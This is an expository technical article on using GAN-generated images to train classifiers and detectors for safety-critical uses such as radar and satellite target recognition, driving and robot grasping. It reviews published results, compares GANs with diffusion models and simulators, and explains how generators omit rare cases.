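# Training Data from Generative Adversarial Networks in Safety-Critical Systems: How Its Flaws Reach Deployed Models

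## How a GAN makes training data, and why real data is scarce

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method in which two neural networks train against each other until one of them can produce new images that resemble a given set of real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. Developers who have only a few real images of a tank, a rare tumour or an obstacle on a dark road can use a GAN to produce many more, then train a recognition system on the enlarged set. If that system guides a weapon, a car or a diagnosis, its mistakes can be fatal, so it matters whether flaws in the artificial images carry over into the system.

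### Labelled images, and why there are too few

The downstream model, meaning the system that developers train on the images and later deploy, is usually a classifier or a detector. A classifier takes an image and returns a class, such as "truck". A detector also returns the position of each object, usually as a box. Both are networks with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the developer's software feeds in an image, compares the network's answer with a label that gives the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with other images many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what a truck looks like, so the network comes to depend on whatever in the images best predicts the labels, which may be the outline of the vehicle or some quirk of the camera. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) warned in *Learning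 from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* that a network can learn details that exist only in artificial images and then do badly on real ones.

A network trained on too few images memorises them and fails on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. ResNet-18, a common classifier, correctly classified 33% of the test images after training on two labelled images per class, and 58% after training on eight.

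The reasons for the shortage differ by field. In *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data*, Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues attribute the shortage of images of military targets to secrecy, the high cost of acquiring them and the changing appearance of threats. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. Radar makes the shortage worse because the image changes with the viewing angle, the frequency band and the polarisation of the waves. *PriSAR* (2026) notes that the data for any one set of conditions are therefore often limited, even when the whole collection looks large.

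In medicine, Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, list rare conditions, strict privacy rules, scattered storage and the work of annotation as reasons real data is scarce. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, add that anomalous events in factories and hospitals are hard to collect because they seldom happen. Footage of a child running in front of a car is also hard to collect, because the event is rare and nobody may stage it for a dataset. Even when images are plentiful, labels may be hard to obtain. Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to train a model to estimate where a person is looking, and found that even human annotators struggle to judge gaze direction from a photograph of an eye.

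### Simulated data and generated data

Synthetic data is artificial data used in place of recorded data, and there are two quite different ways to make it. One is simulation, which uses explicit 3D models and physics, as in a game engine or a radar simulator. Labelling simulated data takes no extra work, because the program sets the position of each object in the scene. However, Fokkinga and colleagues note that simulators take long to develop, that the results depend on the detail of the 3D models, and that the images vary only as much as the simulation allows. A new setting may require more programming.

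Generated data comes from a model, such as a GAN, that has learned from real examples. The model learns from them what a radar image of a turret looks like, so nobody has to work out how the beam scatters off it. But those examples are the model's only source of knowledge about turrets. If a simulator has the wrong wheel diameter, an engineer can find the number in a file and correct it, but a generator has no such file because what it has learned is spread across all its parameters.

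GANs also need a lot of data. De Mitri and colleagues report that a GAN's performance deteriorates rapidly when data are limited, sometimes to the point where the network can only reproduce its training images. Zhai and colleagues call this a paradox, since the shortage of images was the reason for turning to a GAN.

Simulated and real data can be combined. Shrivastava and colleagues took 1.2 million simulated images of eyes, each with a known gaze direction, and 214,000 real photographs of eyes, whose labels they did not use. They trained a "refiner" network to redraw each simulated image in a more realistic style. The refiner is penalised when a second network can tell its images from real ones, and when it changes the pixels of the simulated image too much. Each refined image keeps the simulator's label, on the assumption that the refiner has not moved the iris. The pixel penalty discourages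 such a shift but does not rule it out. The second network judges small patches instead of whole images, because a single strong network judging the whole image led the refiner to exaggerate certain features and leave artefacts. When people sorted refined images from real ones, they were right in 51.7% of 1,000 judgements, about what guessing would give. A gaze estimator did better after training on the refined images than on the raw simulated ones.

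### How the training works

A GAN consists of a generator, $G$, and a discriminator, $D$. The generator takes a list of random numbers, $z$, and turns it into an image, $G(z)$. The discriminator takes an image, $x$, and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. The objective is

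$$V = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log D(x)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average is over the random lists $z$, and the second is over real images $x$, whose distribution is written $p_{\text{data}}$. The value of $V$ rises when $D$ gives real images scores near 1 and generated images scores near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. One round goes like this:

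1. Draw a batch of random lists $z$, turn them into images with the generator, and draw an equal number of real images.
2. Compute the objective on these images and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Draw fresh random lists, and move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, leaving the discriminator as it is.
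4. Start again.

Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step. In practice, they also changed the generator's goal slightly. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ hardly changes when the images improve a little. They therefore trained the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a much stronger signal at that stage and leads to the same end point.

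The generator never receives a real image. It learns about real images only through the discriminator's scores, so nothing in this objective corrects an error that the discriminator does not penalise.

What would an ideal discriminator do? Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's images. For a fixed generator, the score that maximises the objective at each image is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

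An image three times as probable among real images as among generated ones would get 0.75. Putting this ideal discriminator back into the objective leaves the generator with the task of minimising

$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of mismatch) from each distribution to an equal mixture of the two. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. An ideal discriminator therefore pushes the generator towards an exact copy of the real distribution, at which point the discriminator scores every image one half.

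That result holds only for networks of unlimited capacity. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover real generators, which have fixed architectures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, note that the usual step-by-step training may not converge. In practice, $p_{\text{data}}$ means the images somebody collected, so even with unlimited capacity, a generator that matched them perfectly would also reproduce their gaps.

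### Where the label comes from

A plain GAN produces images without labels, so a downstream model that learns from labels cannot train on them directly. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) introduced the usual solution, conditional generation. Both networks receive a label $y$, such as "truck", as an extra input, and the objective contains $D(x|y)$ and $G(z|y)$ in place of $D(x)$ and $G(z)$. Because the discriminator also receives the label, it can learn to reject a sharp image of a 7 labeled 3. Mirza and Osindero demonstrated the method on handwritten digits, generating varied examples of each requested digit.

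Such an image is labelled with the request that produced it, without anyone looking at the picture to identify what it shows. The request and the picture usually agree, but *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) notes that with this method some labels still do not match their images.

In image translation, the generator converts an existing image to another style or sensor type, such as from simulated to realistic or from visible light to infrared, and the converted image keeps the original's label. Developers can train the generator directly on matched pairs that show the same scene both ways, but they seldom have such pairs. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) presented CycleGAN, which needs only a set of images in style $X$ and a separate set in style $Y$.

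The difficulty is that a discriminator for style $Y$ checks only whether the output looks like a $Y$ image. It does not check whether the output shows the same thing as the input. Suppose the sets contain equal numbers of tanks and trucks. A translator that turned every tank into a convincing truck, and every truck into a convincing tank, would satisfy the discriminator completely and get every label wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a translator $G$ from $X$ to $Y$ together with a translator $F$ back from $Y$ to $X$, and added a cycle-consistency loss:

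$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

In this formula $y$ is an image in style $Y$, and the double bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute differences between pixels. The loss is small when a round trip reproduces the original image. They gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses and found that good results required both kinds of loss. It rules out translators that discard information needed to recover the original, but it does not strictly rule out the swap, since $F$ could turn the trucks back into tanks and the round trip would be perfect. The refiner for eye images had a more direct safeguard, because its penalty compares the output with the input.

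A classifier can also learn from generated images without labels. Zhai and colleagues used 5,000 generated radar images only to teach their classifier general features of such images, then trained it on the few real images with their real labels. Wrong labels on generated images therefore cannot harm the classifier, but errors in the images themselves still can.

### Three scores for generated images

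The Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced by Heusel and colleagues, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a pretrained image classifier, and the values in one of its late layers describe the image. The score is $\|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2})$, and lower scores are better. Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of these values over the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are the mean and covariance over the real ones.

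FID combines realism and variety in one number, so *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed measuring them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look realistic, meaning they fall inside the region that real images occupy. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) estimates that region by using another pretrained classifier to turn each real image into a feature vector, then drawing a sphere around each vector that reaches its third-nearest neighbour.

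Conversely, recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region of the generated ones, so it measures how much of the real variety the generator covers. A generator that produced the same flawless truck every time would have high precision but a recall close to zero.

### Diffusion models, and how far they have replaced GANs

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. As Fokkinga and colleagues describe it, training adds random noise to a real image step by step until almost nothing of the image is left, while a network learns to predict the noise present at each step. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. Training is more stable than a GAN's because there is no discriminator to keep in balance with a generator. Making an image is slower, because a diffusion model traditionally needs many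 passes through its network while a GAN needs only one, as *Faster Diffusion Models via Higher-Order Approximation* (2025) explains.

Diffusion models have almost completely replaced GANs for general image generation. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes diffusion as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) dates its dominance from 2020 and reviews newer related models that need only one step, which reduces the GAN's speed advantage. Satellite and aerial image generation is also shifting to diffusion, which *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* (2025) attributes to more stable training and better output.

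It is less clear whether GANs or diffusion models work better for radar. *Cross-Sensor SAR Data Generation Using Diffusion Models and Feature Migration* (2026) reports that diffusion now beats GANs at producing SAR images, but that CycleGAN and similar methods remain the usual choice for translating between radar sensors because they can work with unpaired data. Zhai and colleagues compared both kinds of model on MSTAR, with eight real images per class. A classifier trained with the help of their new GAN reached 71.21% accuracy, nearly the same as the 71.10% for the best diffusion model, while the older GANs all scored below 70%. On SRSDD, a harder set of radar images, the gap was wider, at 51.64% against 44.78%. Two of the diffusion models produced nothing usable on that set, and another more or less copied its training images. Zhai and colleagues were testing their own GAN, but their results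 suggest that diffusion's lead elsewhere may not hold when there are very few real images.

GANs still account for most of the published work on generated medical images. Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed, 119 used GANs and 28 used diffusion models. The count covers January 2020 to September 2025 and excludes image translation. Diffusion's share grew in the later years, so the total probably overstates how often developers would choose GANs now, but it fairly reflects where the existing evidence comes from.

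## Uses in target recognition, driving and robotics, and the gains measured

The strongest evidence for generated data comes from radar, where each additional viewing angle requires another airborne measurement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar*, describe generating new views from a limited set of angles as a main aim of researchers who want more radar images. Developers already enlarge small datasets by shifting, rotating and adding noise to existing images. But Wang, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *SAR Target Image Generation Method Using Azimuth-Controllable Generative Adversarial Network*, object that these copies add no new information about the target and that many violate the laws of radar imaging. A GAN that could produce the missing views would be much more useful than such copies.

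### From radar images to a trained recogniser

Oh and Kim (2021), in *PeaceGAN*, built a GAN whose user can request a vehicle type and a viewing angle. Their pipeline runs as follows:

1. **Real images.** They took 2,747 MSTAR images of ten vehicle types, between 232 and 299 per type, all from a radar looking down at 17°. To keep the GAN from memorising these, they expanded them to 5,000 per type with small rotations, blends of neighbouring views and added speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar.
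2. **Generator.** It receives 64 random numbers, a code for the vehicle type, and the cosine and sine of the viewing angle, and returns an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The cosine and sine matter because 359° and 1° are almost the same view, although the plain numbers are far apart.
3. **Discriminator.** Besides judging whether an image is real, it has one branch that names the vehicle and another that estimates the angle. The second branch adds the penalty $(\cos\theta - \cos\hat\theta)^2 + (\sin\theta - \sin\hat\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is the requested angle and $\hat\theta$ the estimate. The generator therefore loses points for a convincing vehicle that faces the wrong way.
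4. **Generated set.** For each of the 2,747 real images, the trained generator makes one image with the same type and angle.
5. **Recogniser.** A small classifier trains on the generated images alone, then takes a test on 2,425 real images from a radar looking down at 15°.

The classifier got 81.20% of the test images right. The same classifier, trained on the 2,747 real images instead, got 83.71%.

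These two figures show that replacing every real image with a generated one lowered the classifier's performance by about 2.5 percentage points. The loss is small, but a developer who owns the real images has no reason to accept it. Oh and Kim never trained the classifier on real and generated images together, so the figures do not show a gain from adding generated images. The experiment also did not use a GAN's main attraction, which is that it can make more images than it was given.

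Both figures are also low for MSTAR, on which larger networks score well above 90%. Oh and Kim kept their classifier small so that it could not memorise the generated images. The test was also easy, because the training and test images showed the same individual vehicles, taken by the same radar at angles only 2° apart.

The comparison between generators is more informative. A version without the angle input reached 73.03%, while a simpler conditional GAN with the angle input but without the two extra branches reached 77.53%, so controlling the angle added several points. The control was not exact, though; a network trained to read angles had an average error of 2.22° on the real images and 6.83° on the generated ones.

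In another of their checks, a deep classifier that had memorised the real images recognised 99.42% of the generated ones as the requested vehicle. The small classifier still learned less from the generated images than from the real ones, which is a reason for caution.

### Mixing real and generated radar images

Wang and colleagues ran the test missing from *PeaceGAN*. Their generator takes two real images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles and produces a view from in between. They trained a recogniser on real images alone, then on the same images plus the generated views, and repeated the comparison with the real views spaced progressively further apart.

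| Spacing of real views | Real training samples | Real only | Real and generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 550 | 96.22% | 98.22% |
| 10° | 308 | 95.05% | 97.74% |
| 15° | 214 | 93.88% | 97.14% |
| 20° | 167 | 92.53% | 96.44% |

The gain, measured on real images, grows from 2 points to almost 4 as real training images become scarcer. The generated views removed a steadier share of the recogniser's errors, slightly more than half in every row. For the 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer that the recogniser often got wrong, accuracy at 5° spacing rose from 85.23% to 94.66%.

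The generator's images became visibly too smooth at 20° spacing and no longer resembled the real ones at 30°, so Wang and colleagues put the method's limit somewhere between the two. The method also needs some real in-between views, because the generator is trained to match them.

They also report a larger gain when the training samples were cut to 20%. Recognition largely failed with real images alone, while the mixed set still gave about 89%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the generated images came from the 5° experiment, where the generator had trained on more real images than the recogniser was given here.

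Zhai and colleagues' work is a better guide to how much a GAN helps when real images are extremely scarce. With eight real images per vehicle type, a GAN raised their results from 58% to 71%.

### Finding rare objects from six or ten satellite images

Satellite analysts face a harder version of the problem, since they must find an object in a large scene and not just name it. The usual score for this is mean average precision at 50% overlap, or mAP50. It starts from the overlap between the box $A$ that the detector draws and the correct box $B$, known as intersection over union:

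$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and detections below a chosen minimum are discarded. Lowering that minimum keeps more detections, which raises recall (here, the share of real objects found) and usually lowers precision (the share of detections that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP50 is its mean over all classes. A perfect detector has an mAP50 of 1, or 100 when written as a percentage.

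One team tried to build detectors for seven kinds of object in satellite images, including excavators, tugboats and helicopters, from six or ten labelled examples of each. They rendered 3D models of the objects, blended the renders into real satellite scenes, and used a CycleGAN to redraw the area around each object in a more realistic style. They had too few real examples of each target to train the CycleGAN, so they trained it on related objects, such as dump trucks and cement mixers for excavators.

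The GAN-refined images looked better than the unrefined simulated images but were less useful as training data. With six real examples and a standard pretrained network, mean average precision was 0.15 from the real images alone, 0.19 with 30 GAN-refined images added, and 0.21 with 30 unrefined simulated images added instead. When the network had already trained on 19 other types of vehicle and had ten real examples of the target, adding simulated images left the score at 0.28, while adding GAN images lowered it to 0.25.

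The team also used the GAN-refined images to choose a confidence threshold for the detector, which was meant to discard scenes that probably contained nothing of interest. Developers normally use spare real images to choose this threshold, but with only six real examples, the team had none to spare. For detectors trained on six real and 30 simulated images, a threshold meant to keep 95% of the scenes with a target kept 94% to 97% of them and removed about half of the empty scenes.

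For the same detectors, thresholds chosen on unrefined simulated images were meant to keep 80% of the scenes with a target but kept only 4% to 7%. The detectors had learned to recognise the look of simulated objects with high confidence, so the thresholds were far too strict for real ones. Finding out which of the two methods worked took a large set of real test images, which a developer with only six examples would not have.

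Other studies of overhead images reached different conclusions about whether GAN refinement helps. A supplier of synthetic data, using the same public satellite collection, found that CycleGAN refinement was the critical step, and that without it simulated images could not outperform real ones. In a defence study of images for national-security analysts, simulated images took a long time to make and still left a domain gap. Translating the images to close that gap introduced artefacts and required some real images to produce any improvement. Synthetic data usually helped in that study, but adding real images helped much more than adding a similar number of synthetic ones.

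Developers have tried variations on the method. For example, *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021) painted GAN-made textures onto 3D models, while IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness* used CycleGAN to make simulated aircraft look more realistic. These projects differ in their targets, their 3D models and the real images used to train their GANs, so it is not surprising that their results disagree.

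### Driving and robot grasping

In driving, developers have mainly used GANs to change the weather in images. A detector trained on clear days often does worse in fog or snow, and labelled images of bad weather are harder to get. In 2021, Rothmeier and colleagues used CycleGAN to turn clear-weather images into fog, snow and rain, according to a military review by Fokkinga and colleagues. The original labels still fit because adding fog to an image doesn't move the cars in it. CycleGAN gave strong results in their comparison of several methods, but its output was inconsistent and hard to control.

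The best-known robotic example is GraspGAN, which Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues at Google presented in 2017. A robot arm learns to grasp by trying, and real attempts take time and wear out hardware. The team let a simulated arm practise on randomly shaped objects and trained a GAN to make the simulated camera images look realistic. In more than 25,000 test grasps on physical robots, using simulated grasps with these redrawn images cut the number of real attempts needed for a given success rate by a factor of up to 50. When trained on simulated grasps and real images, with no record of which real grasps had succeeded, the system did about as well as one trained on 939,777 labelled real attempts.

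That is a far larger saving than any in the radar studies, but it was not all due to the GAN, which supplied only the appearance and relied on the simulator for the grasps and their outcomes.

Diffusion models have since taken over much of this work. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer, released in 2025, uses depth maps, outlines and labelled regions to turn simulated scenes into realistic video for training robots and cars. The change is less complete in image translation, where Fokkinga and colleagues still counted GAN methods among the best in 2025, alongside hybrids such as CycleGAN-Turbo, which combines a one-step diffusion model with a GAN's training objective.

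### Military vehicles and diffusion models in 2026

Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO report the most informative recent test on military vehicles in ordinary photographs in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*. They collected 959 photographs of 15 vehicle types from the web, set aside 449 for testing, and trained on either 8 or 24 per type.

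The team adapted FLUX, a general text-to-image diffusion model, to each vehicle type using the same few photographs, then generated 150 new images per type. A separate detection model drew the boxes, and each image's class label came from the adapted model that generated it. When the team requested a particular viewpoint, the images often showed the vehicle from the front or slightly to the side instead. So the team made a second set with structural guidance. They rendered a 3D model of the vehicle from the desired angle, extracted its outlines, and used FLUX to fill them in.

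The table gives the mAP50 on real photographs, as an average over three training runs.

| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Generated with guidance only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated with guidance | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, simulated and generated with guidance | 82.7 | 89.3 |

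Generated images added 8.0 points with 8 real images per type and 2.8 points with 24. Guidance added a further 4.1 points when the detector trained only on generated images, and 5.1 when it also trained on real images. With 24 real images, the effect of guidance ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.3, about as much as results varied between runs, and Fokkinga and colleagues concluded that it had no clear benefit there. They suspect that the test photographs mostly showed the frontal, close-range views that FLUX produces without guidance.

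In the table, adding simulated images to 8 real images per type raised the score by 14.9 points, compared with 8.0 for unguided diffusion. Guided diffusion needs the same 3D models that a simulator does. Using 24 real images per type with no synthetic data scored 83.1, slightly more than the best result from 8 real images and every kind of synthetic data (82.7). Collecting the 16 extra photographs of each vehicle is probably cheaper than producing the synthetic data if the vehicle appears on the web, but it may be impossible if an adversary keeps the vehicle hidden.

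### The case for simulators

Some radar researchers would leave out the generator. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, accept that GANs can make simulated radar images more realistic, and report that such refinement has led to recognition rates of almost 95%. But they object that a GAN needs real measurements to learn from, and in defence these may not exist. Camus and colleagues also found in earlier work that a GAN could not refine vehicle types absent from its training data. This fits the satellite experiment, in which a GAN trained on related machines made the images less useful for training.

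Their alternative uses no real training images. They took one ordinary 3D model per vehicle from the internet, assigned generic materials to its surfaces, and computed radar images at every half degree around the vehicle. During training, their software randomly varied the resolution, background, noise and target position, and deleted some of the target's brightest points, so the recogniser could not rely on the details of any one simulation.

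They used two simulators that model radar reflections differently. On real MSTAR images, recognisers trained with one simulator reached 80.58% accuracy, those trained with the other reached 86.35%, and those trained with both reached 87.91%. Most of the remaining errors were plausible, such as mistaking a T-72 tank for the similar T-62, which happened with 20.4% of the T-72 images.

The gap of almost 6 points between two simulators that used the same 3D models shows how much the choice of physics matters. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), the group tested another modelling choice, the ground beneath the vehicle. They found that ignoring variation in the ground could lower a recogniser's accuracy by more than 4 points, so they simulated 30 ground surfaces and produced 648,000 images in under four hours on one graphics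 card. A recogniser trained on the full set reached 87% accuracy.

Both papers come from the company that develops the simulators, working with the French defence ministry. The later one goes too far in calling simulators "the only viable alternative" to real measurements, since Wang and colleagues halved a recogniser's errors with a GAN, starting from fewer than 200 real training samples. A GAN can fill some of the gaps when a developer has real images of a vehicle from only some angles. A simulator is better suited to a vehicle with no real images, because it needs only the vehicle's shape and materials, while a GAN would have nothing to learn from.

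### Archives of real combat footage

For some targets, the shortage of real images is easing. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine agreed in August 2026 to give Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform built around millions of battlefield images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Up to 12 British companies may train models on the platform but may not take the data out of it, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

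Another military dataset, open to NATO and Ukrainian users, has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, according to Zavadska's *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (2026). The American firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on that footage, Hale reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026). Russia's defence ministry has built a service that gives its own drone developers combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

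Developers training a model to recognise common Russian tanks from a drone now have less need of a GAN. But these archives hold mainly camera and infrared images of one war, with its particular equipment and landscape. They are of little use for training models to recognise targets in radar images, or to recognise vehicles that have not yet appeared in combat.

### Can a generator add information?

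There is a general argument that training on generated images should not help. A generator learns from a set of real images, so its output should contain no information about the world that those images lack. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, is the precise form of this argument.

Let $W$ stand for the facts that a recogniser needs, such as how a T-72 differs from a T-62 on radar. Let $D$ be the real training images and $S$ the generated ones. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ measures how much the images reduce uncertainty about the facts. If the generator has learned from $D$ and nothing else, the facts can influence the generated images only through the real ones, and the theorem states that

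$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

Adding the generated images to the real ones does not help either:

$$I(W;D,S) = I(W;D) + I(W;S \mid D) = I(W;D)$$

The middle term, $I(W;S \mid D)$, is the information the generated images add for someone who already has the real ones. It is zero because, once $D$ is fixed, $S$ depends only on the generator's random numbers, which carry no information about tanks. If a tank carries a fuel drum that is visible only from behind, and none of the real images shows the rear, no amount of processing can reveal the drum.

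Accuracy on real images rose in the experiments above even though the theorem is correct. One reason is that the theorem limits the information available to a learner but does not guarantee that the learner will use all of it. A large network that overfits eight images per class leaves much of their information unused. More varied examples make memorising harder and push the network towards features that hold across many images. This is regularisation, which is why even a shifted or rotated copy can improve a classifier without adding information.

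The other reason is that the theorem's condition often fails, because the generator's design adds knowledge beyond what the real images provide. Wang and colleagues built theirs on the assumption that a vehicle's radar image changes gradually between neighbouring angles, so that two views constrain the one between them. The training images alone do not supply this information, so the GAN can offer more than the simple copies the researchers criticise. The assumption worked well up to about 20° and failed at 30°.

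Knowledge also enters through pretraining. FLUX had learned from a huge general collection of images before it was given eight photographs of a howitzer, so it could already draw mud, dusk and dust clouds. The guiding outlines came from 3D models, another outside source. If $P$ is everything the generator has learned or received from elsewhere, the limit rises from $I(W;D)$ to $I(W;D,P)$, which can be much higher.

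How much higher depends on whether the outside knowledge is relevant to the task. A general image model encodes a lot of information about weather, little about the differences between two types of armoured vehicle, and even less about radar. Huang and colleagues find that most existing generative models do not incorporate the physics behind radar images. A GAN trained from scratch on a few hundred radar images is therefore much closer to the closed system that the theorem describes, and has to rely on regularisation and whatever its designers built in.

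The two replies also imply different benefits as real data accumulates. Regularisation matters less once a network has enough real examples to keep it from memorising, which is consistent with the fall from 8.0 points to 2.8 in the diffusion study. Outside knowledge can stay useful for longer, but only where it is correct. If a generator fills a gap with a wrong assumption, the downstream model trains on the result as a labelled example, just as it would on a real photograph.

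## Omission: what the generator leaves out

A generator can also omit things that its training images include. The training images may show tanks from behind, for example, while the generator produces only front and side views. Such omissions are hard to notice because every generated image may look right.

### What counts as an omission

Let $A$ be some kind of image, such as a rear view of a tank. Write $p_{\text{data}}(A)$ for the share of real images that are of this kind, and $p_g(A)$ for the share of generated ones. The ratio

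$$c(A) = \frac{p_g(A)}{p_{\text{data}}(A)}$$

equals 1 when the generator makes rear views as often as they occur in the real set. An omission is complete when the ratio is 0, and partial when it is well below 1. Researchers call a cluster of similar images a "mode", so their usual name for omission is mode dropping. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, distinguish it from mode collapse, in which the generator's output has little variety of any kind and may even shrink to a single image. In practice the two overlap, and many researchers use the terms interchangeably.

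Omission is a separate fault from poor image quality. A blurred tank lowers precision, while a missing rear view lowers recall and can't be detected by checking images one at a time. Omission also differs from memorisation. A generator that reproduced every training image equally often would omit nothing from the training set, although it would add nothing either. A generator whose images are all new can still leave out half of the real variety. If nobody photographed the tank from behind, the collected data caused the gap, not the generator, but the downstream model lacks the rear view either way.

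### Why the training objective allows it

The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for images it has just made. Suppose 95% of the real trucks have covered beds and 5% have open beds, and the generator makes perfect images of covered trucks but none of open trucks. An ideal discriminator would give an open truck a score of 1, because open trucks appear only in the real images. But since the generator never makes an open truck, it never receives that score.

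The generator does get an indirect signal. Covered trucks are slightly too common among its images, so the ideal discriminator scores them $0.95/(0.95+1) \approx 0.487$ instead of 0.5. But every covered truck gets this same score, so a small change to one of them doesn't improve its score or show that open trucks are missing.

The penalty for the omission is also small. If a generator leaves out a small share $a$ of the real images and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence that it is supposed to minimise is about

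$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{a}{2}\log 2$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can be at most $\log 2$. Omitting 5% of the real images incurs about 2.5% of this maximum penalty, and omitting one image in a thousand incurs 0.05%. The penalty is therefore smallest for omitting the rare cases that developers most want from a GAN. By contrast, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the generated one is infinite whenever the generator gives zero probability to something that occurs in the real data.

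Real discriminators are weaker than the ideal one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, started from an earlier proof that, against a discriminator of size $n$, a generator can come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible objective while producing only on the order of $n \log n/\epsilon^2$ different images. They then trained GANs with eight sizes of discriminator and found that the variety of the output grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the theory.

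One remedy is to give the discriminator several images at once, since a lack of variety is easier to detect in a group than in a single image. *PacGAN* (2017) did this with a discriminator only slightly larger than usual. On a benchmark with 1,000 known modes, its generator produced all of them in every trial.

### People missing from churches

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) examined which objects GANs leave out of bedroom and church scenes. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the average area of each class in the two sets.

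The church generator, a Progressive GAN, produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. The same type of GAN, trained on bedrooms, left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps. To summarise such differences in one number, Bau and colleagues used the formula for the FID but replaced the Inception features with the pixel counts for each class. Three bedroom generators scored as follows, with lower scores being better:

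| Images compared with real bedrooms | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

StyleGAN, the newest of the three, came much closer to the real distribution but still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These averages cannot distinguish people who are absent from people drawn too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing people or fences and looked for the closest image each generator could make. Searching directly for random numbers $z$ that make $G(z)$ match the photograph failed on a generator with 15 layers, so they searched instead for the best input to the generator's later layers, which they called $G_f$. Every image from the full generator passes through $G_f$, so the full generator cannot draw anything that $G_f$ cannot.

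In an initial test, the method recovered images the GAN had made itself, where a perfect match exists, with an accuracy above 99%. Large differences between a real photograph and its reconstruction were therefore unlikely to come from a failed search. The test can also understate omissions, because $G_f$ may be able to produce things that the full generator never does.

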